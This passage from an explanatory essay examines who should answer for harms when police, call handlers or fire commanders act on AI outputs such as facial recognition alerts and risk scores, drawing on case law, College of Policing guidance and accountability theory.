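# Accountability for AI in policing and emergency response when a person makes the final decision

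## The tools, the people who use them and what accountability means

Police forces, ambulance services and fire services use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for faces, estimate danger, sort emergency calls and draft text. In most of these uses, the software gives a person a name, a score, a warning or a paragraph, and that person decides what to do. Researchers who study automation call this person the operator, who might be a police officer, a call handler, a dispatcher or the commander at a fire. When the decision does harm, someone should have to explain it. The operator is the obvious candidate but rarely the only one, since an agency (the police force or ambulance service) chose the tool and set it up, and a supplier built it.

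### Four kinds of tool

A facial recognition system converts a photograph of a face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from photographs the police already hold. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The system discards scores below the match threshold, a value between 0 and 1. Some British systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

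Operators receive different results from different kinds of search. In retrospective facial recognition, the police can submit an image after a crime, such as a still from a doorbell camera, and get back a list of the most similar custody photographs. The list may have a fixed length, such as the top 50 candidates, or include everyone above the threshold, as Noyes and Moreton explained in *Written evidence (NTL0026)* to a parliamentary committee. A trained reviewer looks through it and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. British agencies now make more than 300,000 such requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Police inspectors quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* described the result as "intelligence rather than evidence", which means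 it is a lead that the investigator has to corroborate independently before acting.

In live facial recognition, a camera scans passers-by against a watchlist, and an alert sends a nearby officer two images, one of the passer-by and one from the watchlist. According to government evidence published by UK Parliament, the officer then decides, in order, whether the alert is reasonable, whether to engage with the person, and what action to take, if any. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were wrong. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, a figure that evidently counts every face scanned. The officer sees only the alerts, and about 1 in 200 of those was wrong.

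Risk scores estimate how likely a particular person is to suffer or commit harm. Spain runs the largest such scheme for domestic violence, VioGén. A police officer asks the victim set questions, such as whether she has told the aggressor in the last six months that she means to leave him, and software uses the answers to assign one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. High scores led to patrols and tracking of the aggressor's movements, extreme ones could lead to 24-hour surveillance, and low scores led mainly to follow-up calls, as The Star reported in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). A victim rated "medium" could expect a follow-up within 30 days, and one rated "high" within a week. Lina, whose case the BBC reported in *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, was rated "medium" and died before her 30 days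 were up.

Spanish officers may raise the risk level if they think the danger is greater, and they choose the protective measures that go with it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The government announced an overhaul of the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, The Star reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The revised version drops the "no risk" class and requires more detailed input from the police, as StopVAW noted in *Spain* (2025).

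Tools for emergency calls work while the caller is still on the line. *AI in the human world of policing* (Palmer, 2025) describes a trial at Humberside Police in England of software that transcribes a 999 call and searches police databases at the same time. In the test scenario, a woman rang because her former husband was trying to break into her house, and the software found that he held a gun licence, a sign that officers should get there fast. Palmer works for NEC Software Solutions, a supplier, and gives no error rates. Other tools would rank waiting calls by urgency. Palmer cites Alex Murray, the police's national lead for AI, who expects AI to help call handlers prioritise those who need them most.

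The last kind of output is prose. The New Atlas article *AI legal agent designed to guide police during domestic violence calls* describes an app that researchers at Washington State University built for officers at these calls. As the officer records what people say, the app suggests further questions, interprets statutes and case law, and recommends actions such as contacting child protective services. Intelligence summaries are also prose, with a language model condensing a long file into a page for the officer to read. Anyone who sees a score of 0.61 against a threshold of 0.6 can tell that the match barely qualified, but a fluent sentence based on weak evidence reads much like one based on strong evidence, and the reader of a summary cannot see what it omits.

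### Which part of the work the tool takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

Live facial recognition almost completely automates gathering and analysing information, and leaves the choice and the action to the officer. With VioGén, the officer gathers the information by interview, the software analyses it, and the protocol partly settles the choice in advance, because each risk level comes with its own measures. The Washington State app influences the choice by recommending actions, though the officer still makes it. A tool starts to replace human judgement when its choice triggers the action and nobody decides the individual case, as when software sends the nearest ambulance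 to whichever call ranks highest.

A person can make the final choice while a machine does everything that comes before it, but the machine's settings limit the options. An officer cannot consider a face that scored below the threshold, because it never appears on the list. The agency sets that threshold. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a lower threshold produces more potential matches and more wrong ones, that a higher threshold misses more wanted people, and that the police decide on the balance. For retrospective searches, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes a second setting, the number of top matches to return.

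These settings can matter a great deal. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reported that forces complained when a more accurate version of the national system produced fewer potential suspects. The forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and members of ethnic minorities. The person who reviews the resulting list may have had no part in that decision.

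Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes the human's work as well as removing some of it. An officer who once searched for a face now checks a machine's suggestion. The characteristic error in this new task is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what it fails to flag.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

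In politics, "accountability" can mean little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it more narrowly. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its actions to some forum, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences, good or bad.

An account of any case has to identify who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. Suppose an officer arrests the wrong man after a facial recognition match. The actor, who answers, may be the officer or the whole force, since Bovens allows for both individuals and organisations. The forum, to which the actor answers, may be a sergeant, a court, a newspaper or the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates the police in England and Wales. The officer would answer for the arrest and the failure to corroborate the match,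 while the force would more likely answer for the match threshold and the training. Consequences range from criminal penalties and disciplinary measures to bad publicity.

Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though they need not occur. Without that possibility, the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency is not enough either, because a force can post its thresholds on a website without anyone in particular questioning it. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An inspectorate can expose a failing and leave others to apply pressure, which is roughly what the police inspectorate for England and Wales does. It made 16 recommendations on retrospective searches in a report that it announced under the heading *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*.

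In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials. The difference matters for operators because a conscientious call handler may still not have to answer to anyone for their decisions.

Accountability is often in tension with discretion, the freedom to choose among several permissible actions. Legislatures and managers have often tried to increase accountability by limiting discretion. Goldsmith and Yang (2024), in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, argue that AI could in theory increase both, by giving officials better information when they make decisions and helping supervisors see more closely what they decided.

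Moral responsibility is separate from accountability. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when praise or blame would be fitting, whether or not any forum asks them to explain it. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing and what might result, so ignorance excuses only when it is not the person's fault. The control condition requires that the act was up to the person. Many philosophers take this to require a real opportunity to do otherwise, while others think acting on one's own reasons is enough. Both conditions come in degrees, and tools can weaken both. When AlgorithmWatch asked about VioGén's formula, the psychologist in charge of the system called it a simple algorithm and would not disclose the exact version, so an officer who follows the score cannot know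 exactly how it was calculated.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Whoever is liable is often also to blame, but an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong. Accountability doesn't always involve blame either, since an officer can answer fully to an inquiry and leave it with a better reputation.

### What sets these decisions apart

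Doctors and bank clerks also use scores from software to make decisions, but police and emergency work is harder in several respects, starting with how little time people often have. A call handler has perhaps a minute or two, and an officer with a live alert must decide before the passer-by walks out of sight. Christina Shellabarger, one of the Washington State researchers, describes the "huge cognitive load" on an officer who must manage a violent scene while remembering procedures and paperwork. By contrast, an investigator with a retrospective match in a burglary case can usually spend a day checking an alibi.

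Officers also work with poor information. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) studied officers in England and Wales, who must predict serious repeat abuse with little help beyond a flawed questionnaire. The officers predicted badly, in some cases worse than chance. Prediction is hard partly because the worst outcomes are rare. *Can we predict domestic homicide?* (McEwan, Spivak and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 40,000 reports of family violence and found that more than 99% of people with risk factors for killing a relative never do so.

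A correct risk rating can look like a mistake in hindsight. If an officer rates a woman as high risk and sends a patrol, the patrol may prevent the assault, and the file will then show a high rating with no assault after it. Grogger and colleagues had to develop methods to correct for this before they could judge the officers. A supervisor or court that reviews one case at a time has no such correction.

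The person making the decision can cause harm by acting or by holding back. Police officers can stop, search and detain people, and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Facial recognition in policing* that a false match can lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest. POST links retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. But an operator who holds back can do worse harm. The Home Office's *Domestic abuse specialists embedded in 12 more 999 control rooms* describes how Raneem Oudeh and her mother, Khaola Saleem, rang 999 several times in August 2018. The police failed to turn up, and Oudeh's former husband murdered both women.

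### An invented case

Suppose a woman phones the emergency number late at night and says, very quietly, that her former partner is outside her flat. The control room's software transcribes the call but gets the man's surname wrong, so its search of police records misses the assault she reported last year. The software ranks the call as low urgency. Something in her voice bothers the call handler. He could raise the ranking, but he would have to type a justification, while accepting it takes one click. Six other callers are waiting, and he accepts the ranking. Forty minutes later the man breaks in and kills her.

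Many people's choices contributed to her death:

- The former partner killed her, and he is guilty of that whatever anyone else did.
- The call handler accepted the ranking in spite of his doubt.
- The dispatcher, going by the ranking, sent the only free patrol to another address.
- The shift supervisor had told staff to keep calls under three minutes.
- The force's managers bought the tool, set the cut-off for "low urgency", made it slower to raise a ranking than to accept one, and gave staff an hour's training.
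- The supplier's engineers knew from their own tests that transcription failed more often on quiet speech, and they designed a screen that shows the rank without any warning about the sound.
- Ministers and regulators let forces use such tools without independent testing.

The caller might be alive if the call handler had hesitated a little longer, if the engineers had added a warning, or if the managers had paid for another day of training. Knowledge and control also sit with different people. The call handler had the most control over this call but knew almost nothing about why it ranked low, and the engineers who knew about the fault had never heard of the caller.

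### Two disputes

People disagree about who should answer for such a death. Some say the operator should, because he had the authority and the last chance to decide otherwise. Others say the agency and the supplier should, because they set the conditions in which he decided. In their view, blaming only the operator makes him what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little control.

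People who agree about blame can still disagree about how to build the tool. Some think software should inform operators and leave the choice of action to them, because a person can notice what the data lack and can give reasons for the decision. Others think that where software makes fewer mistakes than people, its output should trigger the action directly, because a human check takes time and reintroduces errors.

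## The case for holding the deciding officer or dispatcher accountable

People who would hold the operator accountable need not deny that the agency and the supplier contributed to the harm. They think the operator owes an explanation anyway, and that a faulty tool may improve the operator's excuse without removing the duty to explain. Their argument has four premises:

- The power to arrest someone or to send help belongs to the person who uses it, so that person has to justify using it.
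- That person alone sees the circumstances, such as how a man reacts to hearing a name or how frightened a caller sounds.
- A named person can give reasons, and a supervisor or a judge can ask follow-up questions. Nobody can cross-examine a similarity score.
- People who expect to answer for a decision take more care over it.

The argument is strongest for arrests, because English law already treats them in much this way. It is weaker for dispatchers, and the claim that accountability makes people careful is its least certain part.

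### The constable's own power

Lord Scarman, the judge who reported on the April 1981 riots in Brixton, south London, called discretion "the art of suiting action to circumstance" and described it as the police officer's daily task. Sampson points out in *Should police AI have discretion?* that Scarman was writing about street searches, but the definition fits any of the more intrusive police powers. A statute can define when a search is lawful, but someone at the scene has to decide whether searching this particular teenager, an hour after a fight on the same street, will do more good than harm.

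Fraser Sampson, the UK's former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, says in *AI is coming to policing* that accountability is about people with power using it properly. He argues that when technology amplifies their power, they must answer for how they use the technology too. He leaves open whether an AI system could ever share the blame. He mentions a survey asking thousands of people whether they worried that the police would blame AI if something went wrong. Supporters of operator accountability have the same worry. If the police could fully account for an arrest by saying "the computer flagged him", the arrested man would have nobody left to question.

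In England and Wales, a constable holds a public office, and Parliament gives many police powers to the individual constable rather than to the force. Even a chief constable cannot order an officer to make an arrest that is lawful only if that officer personally has grounds for suspicion.

The leading case on this point began in Northern Ireland in 1985, after a murder. According to a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, reproduced on lagen.nu, four informants who did not know about one another had named Gerard O'Hara as one of those involved. The police intelligence branch briefed a detective superintendent, who briefed an inspector, who briefed the detective constable who made the arrest. The constable testified that a superior had told him O'Hara was involved in the murder and had ordered him to make the arrest.

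O'Hara sued, and the case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The police argued that the order alone gave the constable reasonable grounds for suspicion. The court rejected that argument in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). The arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion and have in mind the facts that make it reasonable. An arrest can therefore be unlawful even when a colleague has excellent evidence, if nobody told the arresting officer about it. Lord Steyn, one of the judges, accepted that there was a strong policy argument for letting officers rely on what their colleagues knew, but he did not think the wording of the statute allowed it.

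Under Lord Steyn's summary in *O'Hara*, an officer may act on hearsay, including a tip-off from the public or information from another officer, and on much less evidence than a prosecution would need. But the officer must have that information at the time of the arrest, and the decision whether to arrest is the officer's, not a superior's. O'Hara lost his case after his barrister chose not to question the constable about the briefing and the trial judge inferred that it had contained enough detail.

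In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008), the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that an officer could not justify an arrest by assuming that his superiors probably had further information they had not shared. A detective constable had arrested Raissi, the brother of another suspect, on suspicion of terrorism ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The police held him for four and a half days and released him without charge. The trial judge reasoned that excusing an officer for relying on his superiors in this way would be only a short step from accepting "obeying orders" as an excuse.

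### An officer who has only an alert

None of these cases involved facial recognition, so they apply to it only by analogy. If an officer arrested a passer-by solely because a live facial recognition camera had flagged him, a court would ask the three questions that Lord Justice Woolf set out in 1988 and the Court of Appeal used in Raissi's case.

The court would first ask whether the officer suspected the man. An officer who thinks "the van flagged him, so I have to bring him in" may not suspect him of anything. One who looks at the two photographs and thinks they show different people does not suspect him. An arrest without that suspicion would be unlawful, however accurate the software was.

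If the officer did suspect him, the court would consider whether a reasonable person with the same information would have done so. That depends heavily on what came with the alert. A watchlist may include missing or vulnerable people as well as suspects, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*, so an officer who knows only that the system flagged a face does not know of any offence. The officer is then much like a constable ordered to make an arrest without being told why. If courts extended the ruling in Raissi's case to software, it would not help the officer to say that there must have been a reason for the alert.

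An alert that includes the watchlist photograph and the suspected offence is more like a proper briefing. The threshold for reasonable suspicion is low enough that even an anonymous tip can meet it. In London, about 199 in 200 alerts have been correct. An officer who knew this rate, compared the photographs and saw a close likeness would have a respectable defence.

However, that record will not necessarily hold in other places. According to the Home Office factsheet, independent tests of the software that London uses found that, with 10,000 images on the watchlist, it had an 89% chance of spotting someone on the list and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not. In a town where one wanted person walks past for every 6,000 other people, the worst-case figure would mean about one false alert for every 0.89 correct ones, so more than half of the alerts would be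 wrong. The Home Office says that the false alert rate has been far lower in practice. Still, the strength of an alert as evidence depends partly on how many wanted people are in the crowd, and an officer on the street may have little idea of that.

Legal opinion is divided on whether an alert alone could ever give an officer reasonable suspicion. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* quotes the academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who argued in 2025 that it does not, because matches can be wrong. In its own description, the Home Office expects the officer to form reasonable grounds after the alert arrives, which supports their view.

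*Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police*, a 2001 Court of Appeal decision, supports the opposite conclusion. A routine check of a car on the police computer brought up a warning that the occupant might have a gun. A rapid response team handcuffed and searched him and took him to a police station, but nobody found a weapon. According to the Law Gazette, the trial judge awarded him £10,000 because the police had not shown that whoever typed the warning had reasonable grounds for it. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the question was whether the arresting officer had acted reasonably in relying on the entry, and the judges thought he had.

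Hough counts against the claim that a computer output can never justify an arrest, but it differs from facial recognition cases in an important way. The officers had the right car, and the doubt was about what someone had written about the man inside it. After a facial recognition alert, the doubt is usually about whether this is the right man, which the officer can check by looking at him and asking who he is. The gun warning in Hough also made it dangerous to wait. The claimant took no part in the appeal, so the judges heard only the police's side.

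Further facts can also weaken an alert. Lord Hope, another judge in O'Hara's case, said that whether a suspicion is reasonable depends on the source of the information and all the surrounding circumstances. If the man shows the officer a passport in another name, the officer has to weigh that against the alert.

Finally, the court would look at how the officer chose whether to arrest. Judges rarely interfere with that choice, and only if it was irrational. The choice still matters in practice because an officer with reasonable grounds can spend a few minutes asking questions before deciding. An officer without such grounds can also ask questions, but, as Yeung and Li note, the person has no duty to answer.

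The law therefore supports the claim that the arresting officer must personally be able to justify the arrest, although the chief officer was the defendant in all three lawsuits. Arresting officers cannot use the software's judgment in place of their own, just as they cannot use a superior's. But they do not have to understand the software if relying on it was reasonable.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

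This line of cases does not apply to dispatchers, who do not arrest anyone. Sampson similarly writes that assigning response teams to incidents adapts action to circumstances but does not involve a discretionary use of power as a search does. The case for holding dispatchers accountable therefore has to rest more on what they can hear and explain than on any special legal authority.

Police officers and staff in England and Wales have a professional standard to meet when they make decisions under uncertainty. *Risk* (2013), published by the College of Policing, their professional body, sets out ten principles for these decisions. The central principle is that reviewers should judge a decision by how well the person made it, because a good decision can end badly and a careless one can end well. The College says nobody should blame a person for the result of a decision that was reasonable in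 the circumstances at the time.

The College considers a decision reasonable if a responsible body of staff of similar rank, specialism and experience would have made a similar one, even if most of them would have decided differently. Reviewers must apply the professional standards of the time, even if standards have improved since. They should also take into account the workload, the available information systems, the quality of supervision and any earlier decisions that led to this one. The College warns that nobody can expect normal standards of decision-making in an emergency, although staff must still act reasonably.

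The invented call handler discussed earlier accepted a low-urgency ranking despite his doubts about the caller's voice. The caller's death would not by itself prove that he decided badly. Reviewers would want to know how many calls were waiting, what his supervisor had told him about keeping calls short, and whether other experienced call handlers would have accepted the ranking. He would still have to explain why he did not act on his doubts. The College considers risk assessment tools useful but limited, and says that they can "enhance professional judgement but not replace it", so the software's low ranking would be only part of his explanation.

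The same guidance casts some doubt on the claim that accountability makes people careful. The College complains that risky decisions have become associated with blame, fear and inquiries, so people avoid making them. After a high-profile failure, forces tend to write more prescriptive rules, and the College describes a criticism that staff then rely on instructions instead of thinking for themselves. Someone who expects to answer for a decision may therefore think harder about it, or may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

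People who expect an inquiry can have a reason to agree with an AI tool. The College advises officers who depart from their force's policy to record why, because the departure could otherwise look improper. That advice is sensible. But if a control room treats the tool's ranking as policy, call handlers have to justify every override, while they can accept any ranking without explanation. Accountability would encourage more careful judgement only if supervisors also questioned people who followed a doubtful recommendation.

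The College's main remedy is to review successful decisions as well as failures, and to support people who can show that they decided well even when harm followed. It also recommends written reasons for decisions where harm is likely or serious, because a record made at the time is more reliable than memory. It does not want people to record everything, because that would leave them little time for other work.

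UK fire and rescue services face a similar problem with procedures. Their national guidance gives incident commanders operational discretion, which lets them depart from standard procedure in rare cases, such as when following it would prevent crews from resolving the incident or when no procedure fits. Saving a life is the clearest justification, and preventing a serious escalation is another. The commander should record the reasons, keep the risk to crews as low as possible and return to normal procedure as soon as the need has passed.

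When several emergency services attend the same incident, their commanders use the Joint Decision Model. They gather information, assess the risks and form a working strategy, consider their powers and procedures, identify options, and then act and review what happened. They repeat the cycle as the situation changes.

Suppose software predicts that a warehouse roof will hold for another fifteen minutes. In the decision model, that prediction is information, which the commander still has to compare with what the crews report, such as a beam that has started to sag. A commander who may set aside a written procedure to save a life can hardly claim that a prediction left no choice. But this operational discretion is meant only for exceptional cases, and a commander who overrode a reliable prediction on a hunch would have to explain that too.

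### Two officers and one wrong alert

Suppose the same camera wrongly flags the same man as wanted for robbery on two days. On Monday, PC Adams glances at the alert and arrests him. On Tuesday, PC Begum compares the two photographs and sees a likeness, but she asks the man his name and looks at his work pass. She then calls the control room and learns that the suspect has a tattoo on his neck, and this man has none. She apologises and lets him go after four minutes.

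The match threshold, the training and everything else the agency and the supplier did were the same on both days, so only the officers' conduct can explain why one of these encounters ended in an arrest. Unless someone can ask Adams to account for his conduct, nobody can say what he did wrong or show new officers why Begum's approach was better.

Begum's questions come from ordinary police practice. Officers in England and Wales learn the National Decision Model as a general method. According to Avon and Somerset Police's *National decision model*, they ask themselves what they do not know and what further information they need at that moment. They also ask whether they could explain the decision in public. Adams would struggle to do so, because his only explanation would be the alert.

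An officer's decision should be judged the same way whatever its outcome. If Monday's alert had been right and Adams had arrested the robber, Adams would have been just as careless, but probably nobody would have complained. An officer who always acted on London's alerts without checking would nearly always pick the right person, and might take this as proof of good judgement. A supervisor who waits for complaints will see only the rare mistakes. If Begum's man had carried no identification, given a confused account of himself and had a similar tattoo, she might reasonably have arrested him and been wrong, in which case she would owe him an explanation and could give a good one.

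Some evidence suggests that officers can do what Begum did. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) quotes Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police as saying that officers recognised all of the force's false alerts in the year to September 2025 as wrong, and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. This is the force's own account, and an officer can do harm without arresting anyone. Officers held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime campaigner, for almost 30 minutes after a false alert in London. They repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him although he had shown them several identity documents, Computer Weekly reported. If that account is accurate, the officers had the evidence they needed to check the alert but still gave the alert more weight.

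### Seconds to decide

The main objection is that holding operators accountable is unfair because the tool's design has taken away much of the knowledge and control that would justify blaming them. An officer may have ten seconds to act before a passer-by disappears into a station, and cannot inspect how the software calculated its score or what went wrong in its tests. A call handler cannot replay a whispered address while the caller is still speaking.

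Supporters can reply that the standard already allows for this. Courts consider only the information the officer had at the time, and Lord Hope accepted that information received in an emergency could justify a suspicion even if it later proved false. The College tells reviewers to make allowances for emergencies and for poor information systems. On this view, Adams has to answer for failing to look properly at two photographs and ask a man his name, both of which he had time to do, but not for the algorithm. If the man had been running towards a crowd with what looked like a knife, the same standard would have required far less checking.

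The reply answers the charge of unfairness, but it does not deal with operators who had time to check and whose judgement the tool had already influenced. The sociologists Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes described officers with facial recognition alerts as more like "intermediaries", who interpret a computer's suggestion. If an alert makes two faces look more alike to an officer than they otherwise would, the officer honestly holds the suspicion, as the law requires, but did not form it independently. An inquiry limited to whether the officer sincerely saw a likeness would miss the alert's influence.

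Comparing people to their peers could also lower the standard for everyone in a badly trained force. Suppose a force gives all its call handlers the same hour of training, and within a year nearly all of them accept nearly every ranking. A call handler who accepts a bad ranking can then truthfully say that a body of similar staff would have done the same. The College's test still requires that body to be a responsible one, but reviewers would need an independent way to decide whether it was.

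When reviewers make more allowances for the operator, the operator answers for less of the harm. Someone else may have been at fault, but an inquiry into the operator's decision will not necessarily identify them. Hough, for example, lost his case because the arresting officer had reasonably trusted a computer warning that Hough might be carrying a gun. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether the person who typed the warning had any good reason to believe it.

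## The case for holding agencies and suppliers accountable

In Hough's case, the court did not look beyond the arresting officer. People who would also hold agencies and suppliers accountable think that anyone who can change how a system behaves should have to explain how they used that ability. An officer who reviews a list of faces chooses which one goes to an investigator, but the agency controls the settings and the training, and the supplier controls the algorithm.

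A practical argument for this principle is that a badly chosen setting affects every search until somebody changes it, while a reviewer's mistake affects one investigation. Disciplining the reviewer does not correct the setting. The principle does not excuse a careless officer, and it leaves open whether a force or a supplier should also have to pay compensation.

### The operator as crumple zone

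*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the person operating it. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as by design.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At 4 am, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's water supply. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The backup supply also failed, because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed the operators that they were shut.

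The operators had no direct reading of the water level either, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, which made the accident much worse. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control room design, but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

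Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes and looks at what led to them. Plant managers had known for weeks about the trouble with the clogged pipe and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Designers had decided which readings would appear in the control room. An operator who reasons sensibly from false readings can still do the wrong thing. Elish notes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, although mistakes by designers and managers are human errors too.

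The rules for approving a system can also shift blame towards the operator. Regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as a piece of software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They lost control of the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that because no certificate covered the handover, the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. A laboratory test of a face-matching algorithm has a similar gap if it leaves out the officer who reviews the results.

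Elish's cases show how operators can get blamed, but not how often they do. Her own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A wrongful arrest or a mishandled emergency call is usually more like Three Mile Island, because a person at a screen could have acted differently.

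### Laundering a decision

Leaders can also avoid blame by pointing to a process. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a university department head who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but doesn't want the anger that would follow. She appoints a committee of people she knows want to abolish it, and when colleagues complain, she tells them the committee made the decision. The philosophers call this agency laundering, because she hides her own part in the decision much as a criminal hides illegal cash among a shop's takings.

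Under their definition, someone launders their agency when five things are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They ensure that another person, process or organisation helps to cause what happens there.
3. They openly or implicitly credit it with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how far they caused the results themselves.
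5. They therefore fail to account properly for events that they are responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would only have to explain why, and she could do so truthfully.

Suppose a chief constable wants to send fewer patrols to shoplifting calls. He buys software that he knows will rank them last, then tells angry shopkeepers that an objective system sets the priorities. Like the head of department, he has presented his own decision as the software's. If he had published his reasons and used the same software to apply them, he would not have hidden his decision, and shopkeepers could have argued with his reasons.

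Rubel and colleagues do not think it is enough for a supplier to say, even honestly, that it never intended a harmful result. In 2017, journalists found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target antisemites. The company replied that it had "never intended or anticipated" this. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was probably true, but think Facebook still owed an explanation of why it had built a system that ran with so little supervision.

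The definition also covers human intermediaries, so an agency could launder its decisions through its own operators. A police force would do this if it chose a tool's settings, knew the tool was biased and never tested whether its officers catch the bias, but answered complaints by saying that trained officers check every result.

### When a human check makes a bad tool acceptable

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that many laws invite agencies to do something similar. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

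Green concluded from earlier research that people cannot reliably do the checking that human oversight policies require. If he is right, requiring human oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public about a tool they might otherwise reject and moves accountability from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it. An agency can promote the tool as better than human judgement and then, when it fails, blame the person who should have corrected it.

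Green's main policing example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The three technology companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they put a poorly tested tool into use.

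Green also finds a contradiction in how courts have handled such tools. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to show judges a score that must never change a sentence. If the score may change one, he argues, the court needs to know whether it is accurate and fair enough to do so, and the judge's discretion does not establish that it is.

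Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it for high-stakes decisions, explaining why it suits the decision and why people should trust it. An agency that relied on human oversight would also need evidence that the oversight works. Without that evidence, Green says, regulators should assume that it does not. Researchers would usually test the tool first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the professionals who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before launch. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

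A police force could test its facial recognition reviewers by giving them some lists that include the right person and others that contain only lookalikes, then counting how often they pick someone innocent. The test would cost little compared with a national system. It would not reproduce the pressure of a live investigation, which is one reason Green wants monitoring to continue afterwards.

Green's rule could also delay tools that would help. It puts the burden of proof on the new tool, not on the agency's existing practice, which may be poor. The officers Grogger and colleagues studied predicted repeat domestic abuse badly, and a long approval process for a better method would leave victims relying on those predictions. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean keeping current practice, since agencies can improve in other ways. That is fair, but an agency may not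 have another improvement ready.

Some of Green's objections would apply even if human oversight were perfect. He supports a ban on police facial recognition because he thinks an accurate, carefully checked system would still expand surveillance. Someone can reject that view and still accept that agencies should test their human checks before relying on them.

### Who set the match threshold

A decision British police made in 2024 shows how much control people above the officer at the screen can have. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces search it with an algorithm the Home Office bought from Cognitec. They run around 25,000 facial searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory. The government commissioned the tests in winter 2023.

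Wilding and Boffey worked out what happened next from internal police documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced any potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

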